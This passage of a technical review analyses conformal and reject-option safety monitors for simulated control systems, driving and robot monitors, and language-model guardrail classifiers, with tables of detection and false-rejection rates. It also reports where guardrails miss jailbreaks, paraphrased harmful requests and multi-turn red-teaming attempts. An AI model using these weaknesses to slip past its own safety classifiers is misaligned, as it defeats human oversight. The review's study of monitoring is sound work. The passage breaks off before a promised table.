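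2. The refined monitor examines a second, larger pool. The checker labels the rejected states, and the method divides them between the training and calibration data. It then retrains both the network and the thresholds.

The first phase is useful because adding difficult states spreads out the calibration scores. Without them, an accurate network gives nearly all calibration states a score close to zero, so a tiny change in a new state's score can change its credibility a lot, which leads to needless rejections.

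The table gives results for five simulated systems, averaged over five runs with 10,000 test states each. "Caught" means the monitor rejected the wrong answer.

| System | Errors caught, before | Rejected, before | Errors caught, after | Rejected, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spiking neuron | 41.6 of 41.8 | 5.68% | 8.2 of 8.2 | 1.16% |
| Artificial pancreas | 51.0 of 51.2 | 6.23% | 10.6 of 10.8 | 1.02% |
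| Helicopter | 80.4 of 82.0 | 9.88% | 21.6 of 22.8 | 2.74% |
| Water tanks | 18.2 of 18.2 | 5.97% | 3.8 of 3.8 | 0.70% |
| Cruise control | 15.2 of 15.2 | 3.46% | 3.8 of 3.8 | 0.51% |

The monitor caught nearly every error while rejecting a small share of states. When the researchers added the same number of random states instead, the rejection rates stayed between 3.9% and 7.2%, so the choice of states mattered.

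Most of the improvement came from a better network, which made about a quarter as many errors after active learning as before. The monitor's rejections were only slightly better targeted. Across the five systems, it rejected about 15 states for each error it caught before active learning and about 13 afterwards.

The results for the dangerous errors are less clear. The monitor accepted an average of 0.2 wrong "safe" answers per run on the 50,000 test states before active learning, and 1.4 afterwards. Over the five runs, that is a total of one before and seven after, so the increase may be chance. The total number of errors fell by three-quarters, so that figure alone would hide the increase. The designer can set stricter thresholds for wrong "safe" answers, although the experiments gave both kinds of error equal weight.

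These test results have no conformal guarantee. Such a guarantee requires the calibration states to be exchangeable with the states the monitor checks at run time, and active learning breaks that condition by adding mostly difficult states. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that active learning preserves the guarantee because the new training and calibration states come from the same source, but this doesn't make them exchangeable with the run-time states.

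A longer version, *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (2021), tested six systems. The conformal monitor caught every error in five of them and did better than monitors built on Bayesian neural networks, which also needed more tuning. All of these systems were simulated, and an exact checker or simulator supplied the labels. In the 2019 tests, the network was right more than 99% of the time before any rejection. Safety classifiers for language models are much less accurate before rejection.

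### Language-model classifiers that may abstain

Many services use a classifier, often called a guardrail, to decide whether a prompt or an answer is harmful. If the classifier is unsure, the service can send the case to a human reviewer. The output being accepted or rejected here is the classifier's verdict, so accepting a verdict of "harmful" means blocking the text without human review.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models in this role. Each model judged about 1,400 items from seven public datasets, about half of them harmful. Hu used the probability a model gave its chosen verdict as its confidence, and measured the error rate when the service accepted only the most confident verdicts. This is the bounded-abstention form of Chow's rule, with verdicts ranked by the model's own probabilities. The last column is calculated from Hu's error rates.

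| Model | Error rate, all accepted | 80% accepted | 50% accepted | Share of errors in the rejected half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

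Rejecting a random half of the items would catch half of the errors and leave the error rate among the rest unchanged. Every model did better than that, but by varying amounts. If reviewers checked the rejected half, about one in 23 of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong with the best model, and one in four with OLMo. These are fairly small open models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the largest current models. Hu also treats the Qwen2.5-32B result as only indicative, because that model ran once and at mixed numerical precision.

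All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which uses one number per model to make its probabilities less extreme. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the error rates in the table did not change, because the correction does not change the ranking of the items. This fits the analysis by Franc and colleagues. Better probabilities would help a service that sets its threshold by weighing the harm of an error against the burden of a rejection, but a service that can review half of its items needs a better ranking.

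An error rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors a model makes. When OLMo had to judge every item, it missed 54% of the harmful ones and flagged 10% of the benign ones. Llama missed 8% of the harmful ones but flagged 85% of the benign ones. If 2% of items were harmful, OLMo's overall error rate would fall to about 11% and Llama's would rise to about 83%. OLMo would look far better even though it lets through about seven times as much harmful content.

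Hu also tested four classifiers built for moderation but does not report their error rates at 50% acceptance. Averaged over all acceptance rates, their error rates were 6.9% for WildGuard, 8.3% for Aegis, 9.4% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.4% for ShieldGemma, compared with 14.0% for the general-purpose models. The training data for WildGuard and Aegis overlapped with part of the test, which may have helped them. ShieldGemma flagged only 3.8% of benign items but missed half of the harmful ones, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

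#### A second model to judge the first

Some guardrails return only a verdict, with no confidence score, and privacy rules may prevent staff from reading the prompts to check the verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate model to estimate whether each verdict is correct from only the prompt and the verdict. The service can then accept the verdicts with the highest scores and send the others to a stronger classifier.

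The test used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety rules, hidden instructions and ordinary text. For each dataset, the second model trained on the other 12, so it was always tested on an unfamiliar kind of data. On average across the datasets, the three guardrails were wrong about 31% to 42% of the time and missed roughly half of the unsafe inputs.

With the best ranking for each guardrail, the service could keep between 23.8% and 36.1% of verdicts at an observed error rate of at most 10%. If the limit were 15%, it could keep between 37.5% and 52.0%. At the 10% limit, a reject option on these guardrails would therefore leave at least 63.9% of verdicts for some other check.

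Even these shares may be hard to reach in use. Faulkner and colleagues measured them on labelled test data pooled across the datasets, but a service facing unfamiliar prompts would have to choose the threshold without such labels. It also could not treat the scores as probabilities, because even the best-calibrated of the second models had a calibration error of about 21 percentage points. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to rank verdicts and advise against using them to estimate a guardrail's accuracy.

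Stricter privacy rules made the method much weaker. When the second model saw only a noisy string of bits derived from each prompt, the service could keep 14.4% of the verdicts from one guardrail and less than 2% from the other two, at 10% error. In another version, GPT-5.4 judged the verdicts after seeing ten examples. It was the best at finding errors but answered only "correct" or "incorrect", so the service could not use it to adjust the acceptance rate.

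### When the confused labels are both harmless

So far, every rule in this section has ranked answers by the chance that they are wrong. For a safety monitor, that can be the wrong ranking. Suppose the drone's classifier gives these probabilities for three possible landing zones:

| Image | Grass | Gravel | Road | People | Chance that "grass" is wrong | Chance of a hazard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
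| G | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0 | 45% | 1% |
| H | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0 | 45% | 44% |
| J | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 12% | 12% |

If the penalty for a rejection is 0.2, Chow's rule rejects G and H and accepts J. It treats G and H as equally risky, although H is 44 times as likely to be a road. It also rejects G but accepts J, even though G is much safer to land on. The single-label rule makes the same three decisions if the prediction sets are {grass, gravel} for G, {grass, road} for H and {grass} for J.

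Better probabilities would not solve this problem, because the example already assumes the probabilities are correct. More detailed labels can make it worse. If the designer replaces "grass" with "short grass" and "long grass", both labels may often be plausible, and the single-label rule will then reject landings that are safe on either kind of grass.

Rejecting an output can also waste a reviewer's time when the monitor is only unsure which of two hazard labels applies. If a service blocks both harassment and hate speech, for example, a reviewer doesn't need to decide which of the two a message is. Hu's test avoids such cases by merging the categories, so all 14 types of harm in one of its source datasets count as "flag".

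After the labels are merged, the only possible confusion is between harmful and harmless, but the reject option still applies equally to both verdicts. In Neural Predictive Monitoring, an "unsafe" answer would already make the machine switch to its fallback. If a rejection triggers the same fallback, only rejecting a "safe" answer can prevent an accident, because rejecting a doubtful "unsafe" answer doesn't change what the machine does.

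Franc and colleagues allow a different cost for each kind of mistake, which can correct the ranking. If mistaking gravel for grass has a cost of 0 and landing on a hazard has a cost of 1, the risk of each landing is the chance of a hazard. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the monitor accepts G and J and rejects only H. Setting these costs requires the designer to decide which labels are hazardous, as do the any-label and all-labels rules.

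## What do experiments show about rejecting on one hazardous label or only when all are hazardous?

Most experiments test only one of the two rules, any-label or all-labels. The driving monitor of Marques and colleagues follows the any-label rule, but its published figures are detailed enough to estimate what the all-labels rule would have done with the same prediction sets.

### A monitor for planned driving paths

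Marques and colleagues drew a car's planned path onto the image from its front camera and asked a vision-language model whether the path was safe. The car drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, through deliberately difficult scenes with hard-braking traffic, pedestrians on the road, or walls. A path counted as UNSAFE if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision.

The monitor ignores the model's actual answer and uses the internal state that precedes it. With ε = 0.1, it works as follows:

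1. A simple classifier, called a probe, turns the model's internal state into a probability that the path is unsafe. The probe learned from 19,528 labelled frames.
2. The monitor places the frame on a two-dimensional map, where frames with similar internal states lie close together.
3. For each label, it calculates a provisional threshold from the scores of the learning frames with that label. Frames that are nearby on the map count for more, so the threshold can differ between kinds of scene.
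4. It adds a fixed correction to each threshold. The corrections come from another 5,606 frames, 856 of them unsafe, and restore the coverage guarantee that the weighting would otherwise lose.
5. It rejects the path if UNSAFE is plausible.

The test set had 15,321 frames, 2,489 of them unsafe, from scenarios not used to calibrate the monitor. The researchers tested two 8-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2. They also tested versions of the monitor with one part removed, and two versions that used the models' uncalibrated probabilities. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow from its other figures.

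| Version | Model | Detection rate | False-rejection rate | Both labels plausible | All frames rejected | Only UNSAFE plausible |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full monitor | Qwen | 89.6% | 51.8% | 37.6% | 57.9% | 20.3% |
| Full monitor | Cosmos | 88.4% | 44.5% | 33.6% | 51.6% | 18.0% |
| No map | Qwen | 84.3% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 48.5% | 20.2% |
| No map | Cosmos | 82.4% | 37.9% | 26.8% | 45.1% | 18.3% |
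| Same thresholds in every scene | Qwen | 77.5% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 35.8% | 17.2% |
| Same thresholds in every scene | Cosmos | 80.5% | 30.4% | 21.3% | 38.5% | 17.2% |
| One threshold for both labels | Qwen | 70.9% | 15.4% | 6.1% | 24.4% | 18.3% |
| One threshold for both labels | Cosmos | 66.7% | 11.9% | 5.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| No probe | Qwen | 99.2% | 95.6% | 89.4% | 96.2% | 6.8% |
| No probe | Cosmos | 99.6% | 99.0% | 89.3% | 99.1% | 9.8% |
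| Uncalibrated, one label | Qwen | 4.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Uncalibrated, one label | Cosmos | 39.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Uncalibrated, up to two labels | Qwen | 20.1% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 0.1% |
| Uncalibrated, up to two labels | Cosmos | 78.1% | 37.3% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0% |

The full monitor came close to its target of 90% detection with both models. If all frames were independent, chance alone would put the measured rate between about 88% and 92% nine times out of ten, and both results lie in that range. But the real uncertainty is larger, because the whole dataset of 40,455 frames came from only 90 drives and neighbouring frames look much alike.

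The monitor rejected more than half of all frames, and only about a quarter of these rejections were correct (25% with Qwen and 28% with Cosmos).

The versions without the probe caught 99% of the unsafe frames but also rejected nearly all the safe ones, because the models' own probabilities separated safe from unsafe frames poorly. The paper calls these versions impractical.

It is less clear how much the map and the scene-dependent thresholds help. With Qwen, every version that detected more hazards also rejected more safe frames, from 70.9% detection with 15.4% false rejections up to 89.6% with 51.8%. The versions may mostly be different points on similar curves of detection against false rejections. The monitor with the same thresholds in every scene missed its 90% target, but it too would have caught more hazards at a lower ε. The versions would have to be compared at equal false-rejection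 rates to find out whether scene-dependent thresholds improve the monitor.

### What the all-labels rule would have done

With only two labels, the all-labels rule rejects a frame when SAFE is not plausible. For the full monitor with Qwen, we can estimate the number of such frames:

1. UNSAFE was plausible in 89.6% of the 2,489 unsafe frames and 51.8% of the 12,832 safe ones. That makes 2,230 + 6,647 = 8,877 frames, which the any-label rule rejects.
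2. Both labels were plausible in 37.6% of all frames, or 5,761.
3. In the remaining 3,116 frames, 20.3% of the test set, UNSAFE was the only plausible label. The all-labels rule rejects these frames and any with an empty set.

If empty sets were rare, the car would therefore have stopped on about a fifth of the frames instead of well over half. How many hazards it would have caught depends on how many of the 3,116 frames were truly unsafe. The paper gives the coverage of UNSAFE but omits the coverage of SAFE, which would help answer this.

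The method aims for 90% coverage of both labels. If it achieved this for SAFE, then SAFE was missing from the sets of 10% of the safe frames, or 1,283. Even if all of these were among the 3,116, the remaining 1,833 were unsafe, so the all-labels rule would have caught at least 74% of the unsafe frames. The same calculation for Cosmos gives at least 59%.

| Model | Rate | Any-label (reported) | All-labels (if SAFE coverage was 90%) |
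|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen | Detection | 89.6% | at least 74% |
| Qwen | False rejection | 51.8% | 10% |
| Cosmos | Detection | 88.4% | at least 59% |
| Cosmos | False rejection | 44.5% | 10% |

These lower limits drop by about 5 points for each percentage point that SAFE coverage falls below 90%. If coverage was 85%, they are only 48% for Qwen and 34% for Cosmos.

There is also some reason to doubt the assumption. With 74% detection and 10% false rejections, the all-labels rule would do better on both measures than the version with one threshold for both labels, which had 70.9% and 15.4%, even though both use the same probe and scores. Thresholds that vary by label and scene could explain the difference, but SAFE coverage may instead have been lower than 90%, since the test scenarios were new.

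Whatever is assumed about SAFE, the all-labels rule would have rejected at least 6.9% of the safe frames. UNSAFE was the only plausible label in 3,116 frames. It was plausible in only 2,230 unsafe frames, so at least 886 of the 3,116 were safe.

The two rules differ in how they treat ambiguous frames. If SAFE coverage was 90%, at most 397 of Qwen's 5,761 ambiguous frames were unsafe, about 7%. By rejecting them all, the any-label rule would have caused at least 13 needless stops for each additional hazard it caught. For Cosmos, it would have caused at least 6. A designer might accept that many needless stops to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but not if every stop is an emergency stop on a motorway.

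The last column of the large table also shows that calibration affects the two rules differently. In the four versions that use the probe, the any-label rule rejected between 20.8% and 57.9% of frames, while the share with only UNSAFE plausible, which the all-hazardous rule rejects, stayed between 15.6% and 20.3%. The changes to the method mostly turned single-label sets into ambiguous ones or the reverse, which affects a monitor much more if it rejects ambiguous sets.

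Without calibration, the all-labels rule can miss almost all unsafe frames. The last version in the table presumably treats a label as plausible if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.1. With Cosmos, the any-label rule then caught 78.1% of the unsafe frames. But UNSAFE was the only plausible label in at most about 20 frames in the whole test set, allowing for rounding, so the all-labels rule would have caught less than 1%. Cosmos often gave UNSAFE the higher probability, but almost never one above 0.9.

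### A taxiing aircraft with fifteen possible states

The driving monitor has only one hazard label. Scarbro and colleagues' taxiing monitor applies the any-label rule to 15 possible states (five distances from the centre line, each with three headings) and rejects an action if it is too risky in any plausible state.

The researchers used a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway in place of the aircraft. They placed it at random positions, collected 5,500 camera images, and used 825 of them (15%) for calibration. To decide which actions are safe enough, they used a model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a mathematical model of the robot's movements. For each state and action, it calculates the chance that the robot will leave the taxiway or turn too far within five steps if it steers as well as possible after that action. The monitor allows the action in that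 state if this chance is no higher than a chosen limit of 10%, 20% or 30%.

For comparison, the researchers used a monitor that relies only on the network's single best estimate of the state, which is the top-label rule. The experiment is therefore a rare test of two rules with the same perception model. For runs of up to 30 steps, the model checker calculated the chance that the robot would fail, complete the run, or get stuck because the monitor rejected all three actions.

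Suppose the robot is near one edge of the taxiway but the network cannot determine which. Only "right" is safe near the left edge, and only "left" is safe near the right edge, so the any-label rule rejects every action. Under the top-label rule, the network picks one edge and the robot steers away from it, which is dangerous if the estimate is wrong.

With 95% coverage, the robot generally failed less often and completed more runs with the any-label monitor than with the top-label monitor. At 99% and 99.5%, the prediction sets were larger and the robot was very likely to get stuck. It still failed less often than with the top-label monitor, but it also completed fewer runs. Lowering the limit on risk had a similar effect at these levels, but at 95% coverage it reduced failures and made the robot only slightly more likely to get stuck.

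The failure rates at high coverage are lower partly because a stuck robot in the experiment stops for good and can no longer fail. In real use, the result would also depend on how safe the fallback was, which the experiment leaves out.

The all-labels rule would never get this robot stuck, as long as the prediction set is not empty. The rule rejects an action only if it is too risky in every plausible state, and in the model every state has at least one action that is safe enough. The rule therefore always allows some action, but that action may be safe enough in only one of the plausible states. In the example above, the rule would allow the robot to steer either way.

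The paper also proves a bound on failures for an aircraft that always knows its true state and never gets stuck. If the limit on risk is λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

For λ = 10%, this gives 41% for 5 steps and 96% for 30, so the bound is almost uninformative for long runs even when perception is perfect. The paper proves no such bound for an aircraft that may misjudge its state, and the evidence for the any-label rule here comes from the simulation.

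Coverage in this experiment is also only an average over the 15 states. The 825 calibration images average 55 per state, but calibrating each state separately would require at least 99 images per state for 99% coverage and 199 per state, or nearly 3,000 in all, for 99.5%. Without separate calibration, coverage could be lowest in states near the edge of the taxiway, where a wrong estimate is most dangerous.

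### Language-model monitors that limit false rejections

A monitor that rejects only when all labels are hazardous bounds false rejections but not missed hazards, so experiments are needed to measure how many hazards it catches. The main monitor of Schirmer and colleagues is of this kind. It raises an alarm as soon as a safety score falls below a fixed threshold.

Only the lowest score in a conversation therefore matters. If the monitor may reject 20% of safe conversations, the designer finds the lowest score in each safe calibration conversation and sets the threshold so that about 20% of these scores fall below it. A harmful conversation is caught only if its lowest score is below the threshold.

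*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate detection rates for this monitor when the limit on false rejections is 20%:

| Test | Source of the safety scores | Detection rate |
|---|---|---:|
| FineHarm (harmful answers) | small model trained on FineHarm | 99.5% |
| MATH, solutions by Mistral-7B | model trained to check mathematical steps | 80% |
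| MATH, solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | model trained to check mathematical steps | 75% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming (attempts to elicit harm) | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | 32% |

The original paper presents its results as charts. The only results given in its text are that detection was close to 100% on FineHarm and stayed below 80% on Red Teaming, which fits the article's figures. The article makes at least one mistake, describing FineHarm's single exchanges as conversations with several turns, so its exact numbers may also be wrong.

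The difference between the datasets is large in any case. Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations, 20 of them harmful, and the monitor uses its full allowance of false rejections. It then stops 196 harmless conversations on either kind of data. With the FineHarm detection rate, it also stops nearly all of the 20 harmful ones. With the Red Teaming rate, it stops only about six, compared with four if it stopped a random fifth of all conversations.

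Schirmer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the scores. The FineHarm scores came from a model trained on similar data to judge unfinished answers, while Llama Guard had no such training. But the tasks also differ. In the Red Teaming data, people tried over several turns to make a model misbehave, and each conversation has a rating of how well the attempt succeeded.

How a monitor uses its scores also matters. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that a more complex monitor, e-valuator, caught 54% of the harmful conversations in the Red Teaming data at the same limit. It used the same Llama Guard scores but combined the whole history of scores at each turn. But its alarms came on average 55% of the way through a conversation, compared with 26% for the simpler monitor. If harmful text reaches the user as the model writes it, a late detection may prevent little harm.

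On the other tests, the two monitors had similar detection rates. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its limit on false rejections for Mistral's solutions at the two strictest settings, 5% and 10%. It caught more wrong solutions at those settings, but partly because it rejected too many correct ones.

### Robot monitors that look for unlikely successes

The failure detector in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, another all-labels monitor, computes its failure scores from the internal state of the model that controls the robot. It was trained on whole runs labelled "success" or "failure", with no labels showing when anything went wrong.

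The tests allowed false-rejection rates of 15%, 20% and 25% and averaged the results. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. A monitor that raises alarms at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%, whatever its limit on false rejections.

The detector's balanced accuracy was 83% to 89% on ten simulated tasks with two control models, including on tasks it had not trained on. Balanced accuracy was 91% to 97% on a real robot arm and lowest, at 71%, on unfamiliar tasks in another simulator.

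Some of the simpler monitors in the comparison did no better than chance. Four monitors for OpenVLA, a control model that produces its movements as tokens, used the token probabilities as their failure score and had a balanced accuracy between 49% and 53%. Their alarms were almost unrelated to failures, even though their thresholds came from the same conformal method with the same limits on false rejections.

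Balanced accuracy does not show how a monitor's errors divide into misses and false rejections. For the control model π0, we can estimate both rates by using a second measure, which weights successful and failed runs by how common they are. About 84% of π0's runs succeeded. On familiar tasks, balanced accuracy was 88.5% and the weighted measure was 92.6%, which together imply that the monitor caught roughly 83% of failures and raised an alarm in roughly 6% of successful runs. These estimates are approximate because the share of successful runs varied between test splits, but the false-rejection rate was apparently well below the limit.

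The shape of the threshold made a large difference for π0 but almost none for OpenVLA. The detector normally uses a threshold that changes during the run and is higher at moments when successful runs vary more. When the researchers replaced it with a constant threshold, keeping the same scores and limits, balanced accuracy for π0 on familiar tasks fell from 88.5% to 72.9%. The same calculation gives the constant threshold a detection rate of roughly 54% and a false-rejection rate of roughly 8%, both worse than with the changing threshold.

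A likely explanation is that a constant threshold has to be high enough for the most variable part of a successful run, so it misses failures at calmer moments. Schirmer and colleagues also use a constant threshold in their language-model monitor and suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work.

#### Testing both errors at once

A designer who has examples of both successes and failures does not have to leave one error unbounded. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a test with two targets for a robot monitor. At most a share α of successful runs may have an alarm, and at least a share β of failed runs must have one by the time the robot fails. For a given threshold, the test works as follows:

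1. Count the calibration successes with an alarm. Calculate how likely such a low count would be if the true false-rejection rate were α.
2. Count the calibration failures without an alarm in time. Calculate how likely such a low count would be if the true miss rate were 1 − β.
3. Take the larger of these two probabilities. If it is small enough, the threshold passes.

If a designer wants 95% confidence that a monitor falsely rejects at most 10% of successes and detects at least 90% of failures, a test on 100 successes and 100 failures allows at most four errors of each kind for a threshold chosen in advance. Five errors of either kind are too many because a monitor with a true error rate of 10% would make five or fewer about 6% of the time, which is above the 5% allowed. If the designer tries several thresholds, the test needs a further correction.

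Unlike the any-label and all-labels guarantees, this test can fail. No threshold will pass if the scores do not separate successes from failures well enough. For example, no tested version of the driving monitor with Qwen came close to 90% detection with 10% false rejections.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to apply the any-label and all-labels rules to the same prediction sets and report both rules' detection and false-rejection rates. The taxiing experiment compares the any-label rule with the top-label rule. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues study the single-label rule, and the monitor in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* uses only the any-label rule.

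Schirmer and colleagues come closest to comparing the two rules, because they calibrated their mathematics monitor once to limit false rejections and once to limit misses. But the monitor has one score and one threshold, so the two versions can only be different points on the same trade-off curve. The same is true of the driving monitor when it uses the same thresholds in every scene.

Zwart's counts for chemical toxicity tests, described earlier, allow a comparison of the two rules on the same prediction sets. Switching from the any-label to the all-labels rule lowered the detection rate by about 21 percentage points in one test and 41 in the other. The drop can thus vary widely even between tests with the same coverage target, and neither result necessarily holds for a car.

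We could evaluate the all-labels rule for the driving monitor if we knew how often SAFE was plausible in safe frames and how often it was plausible in unsafe frames. Subtracting the first percentage from 100% would give the rule's false-rejection rate, and subtracting the second would give its detection rate.

Even then, comparing the rules at a single ε would mostly confirm that the any-label rule catches more hazards and rejects more safe outputs, which the definitions already imply. A more useful experiment would vary ε for each rule and compare detection rates at equal false-rejection rates. These detection rates can differ when there are several labels or when thresholds depend on the scene, but nobody seems to have measured which rule does better for such monitors.

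## When do the guarantees fail?

A conformal guarantee applies to one new case that is exchangeable with the calibration cases and has one true label. A monitor in use may face rare hazards, changing inputs, many checks in a row and labels on which experts disagree. Some of these conditions break the guarantee, while others leave it valid but allow errors to concentrate in the cases where they do the most harm.

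### Rare hazards

When hazards are rare, benign cases almost entirely determine a threshold that both labels share. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, measured the effect on 15 public datasets with two labels each, such as fraudulent and legitimate card payments. The rarer label made up between 0.17% and 30% of the cases. They trained seven kinds of model on each dataset and set ε at 0.1 throughout. On average, they found:

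| | Average calibration | Separate calibration for each label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage of the rarer label | 30.5% | 92.2% |
| Sets with both labels or neither | 12.5% | 38.3% |
| Sets with both labels | about 8% | about 37% |
| Empty sets | about 4% | about 1% |

The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the average set sizes, 1.04 and 1.36 labels.

If the rarer label is the hazard label, an any-label monitor that accepts empty sets catches a hazard exactly when that label is plausible. It would have missed 69.5% of the hazards with average calibration and 7.8% with separate calibration, which is within the 10% limit. The all-labels rule keeps its bound on false rejections with either calibration.

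The worst result came from sensor data on Scania trucks, where 1.7% of the records show a failure of the air pressure system. With one kind of model, average calibration covered only 0.8% of the failures, while separate calibration covered 89.8%. An accurate model can cause coverage this low. If it gives nine in ten sound trucks a probability of at least 0.999 for "sound", any label needs a probability of about 0.999 to enter the set under the shared threshold. A failing truck rarely gets such a high probability for "failure", so its set usually either contains only "sound" or is empty. A monitor that rejects empty sets might therefore catch many of these failures, even though they all count as errors in the coverage figure.

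Average calibration can leave many cases of a label uncovered even when the label isn't very rare. In a dataset of credit-card customers, 22% of whom defaulted, it covered 57.7% of the defaults. In the driving data used by Marques and colleagues, 16% of frames were unsafe, and their monitor detected about 20 percentage points fewer hazards when both labels shared a threshold than when each had its own.

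Separate calibration increases rejections. Under the single-label rule that Singh and colleagues use, it raises the share of cases sent to a human reviewer from 12.5% to 38.3%. They argue that the extra reviews can be worth their cost, but their cost figures are unreliable. They report the average cost of the same baseline method as 0.340 per case in one place and 0.510 in another.

Each label also needs enough calibration examples. One of the 15 datasets contains only about 50 oil spills, so setting aside a fifth of the dataset for calibration would provide about 10 spills, barely more than the minimum of 9 for ε = 0.1. Singh and colleagues recommend smoothing the scores or pooling similar labels when a label has fewer than 50 calibration examples.

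### Changing inputs

If the inputs change after calibration, the threshold may no longer fit them. An any-label monitor misses too many hazards if new hazards look more harmless than the old ones, for example when people reword a forbidden request. An all-labels monitor rejects too many benign outputs if benign outputs start to look unusual, for example when snow covers a familiar road. Bounds that hold separately for each label still hold if the only change is how common hazards are.

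#### Moving ε after each error

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal prediction in 2021 for data that may change in any way. After each output, the method checks whether the prediction set contained the true label and adjusts the significance level:

ε(t+1) = ε(t) + γ(ε − e(t))

Here ε is the target, ε(t) is the level in use at step t, and e(t) is 1 if the true label was missing from the set and 0 otherwise. The learning rate γ controls the size of the adjustments. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers the level by 0.0045 and each correct set raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct sets offset one error.

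The resulting bound needs no assumption about the data:

1. If the level falls to 0 or below, every label is plausible. No error can then occur, so the level rises again. It therefore never falls below −γ.
2. Adding up the adjustments over T steps shows that the level changes in total by γ × (εT − number of errors).
3. If the level starts at ε, it can fall by at most ε + γ. The number of errors is therefore at most εT + (ε + γ)/γ.

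With the values above, the bound allows at most 0.1T + 21 errors in T steps. Over 200 steps, up to 41 sets (20.5%) could lack the true label. The bound comes within one percentage point of the target only after 2,100 steps. A larger learning rate tightens it, and γ = 0.05 allows only three errors beyond 0.1T. But at that rate, three errors in a row would push the level below 0, where an any-label monitor rejects everything and an all-labels monitor accepts everything.

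The bound applies to errors across all outputs, as average coverage does, so a monitor can satisfy it and still miss most cases of a rare hazard. The errors may also cluster just after a change, when the old threshold fits worst.

The method needs the true label after each decision, but rejecting an output can make that label impossible to observe. If a monitor stops a car, nobody learns whether the planned path would have led to a collision.

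#### A monitor that also retrains its predictor

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) combines the adaptive method with incremental learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data. The monitor predicts a car's path five steps ahead and calculates the car's clearance, which is how far beyond a minimum distance it will stay from every obstacle. Adaptive conformal prediction supplies a margin for error. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than this margin, so it follows the any-label rule. Five steps later, it compares the predicted clearance with the actual clearance and adjusts ε.

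On unfamiliar inputs, the predictions get worse and the margin grows, which causes false alarms. The monitor therefore saves the runs with large prediction errors, sorts them into groups of similar runs, and trains an additional predictor for each group. At each step, it uses the predictor whose training data best match the car's recent movements.

One test simulated a small car in a hallway that measured distances with 21 laser beams. When five beams were missing, ordinary conformal prediction caught 56% of the safety violations, and the predictor with no margin caught 48%. In a racing simulation with up to five other cars instead of one, they caught 90% and 82%. Lin and colleagues report that the combined monitor caught more violations than the alternatives in nearly all cases, while losing less precision (the share of alarms that are correct) than the adaptive method alone.

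The monitor needs data from the new conditions before it can learn from them. For the missing laser beams, the training gave more weight to runs that ended in a crash. A real operator would have to get such runs from a simulator or accidents.

Adaptive conformal prediction also reacts the same way to a near miss and a serious collision. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, replace e(t) with e(t) × (1 + βc), where c measures the severity of the violation from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.005, ε = 0.1 and β = 4, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 if there is no violation and by 0.0245 if the violation is the most severe. They designed the method for a controller that chooses its own actions, but a monitor could use the same adjustment.

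#### Recalibrating without new labels

Services that screen prompts for a language model rarely learn the true labels in time to adjust ε after each prompt. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a two-part alternative. A detector compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from before deployment and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. Conformal prediction then recalibrates by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts.

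The detector test used 800 streams of prompts, one for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety rules). The detector raised an alarm in every stream, and the alarm was valid in 86.8% of them. In the rest, it came before the change or also occurred in a matching stream with no change. With the smaller window, valid alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

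All the earlier prompts were harmless and most of the changed ones were harmful, so the test mainly shows that the detector responds to a sudden increase in harmful prompts. It does not show that the detector responds to a loss of accuracy. A more varied mix of harmless prompts can also trigger it. When Leong mixed ordinary prompts from several sources, including stories, computer code and long conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

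Recalibration did much worse than detection. Leong tested it separately on 12 combinations of classifier and change, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows coverage of the changed prompts before and after recalibration, calculated from the published differences:

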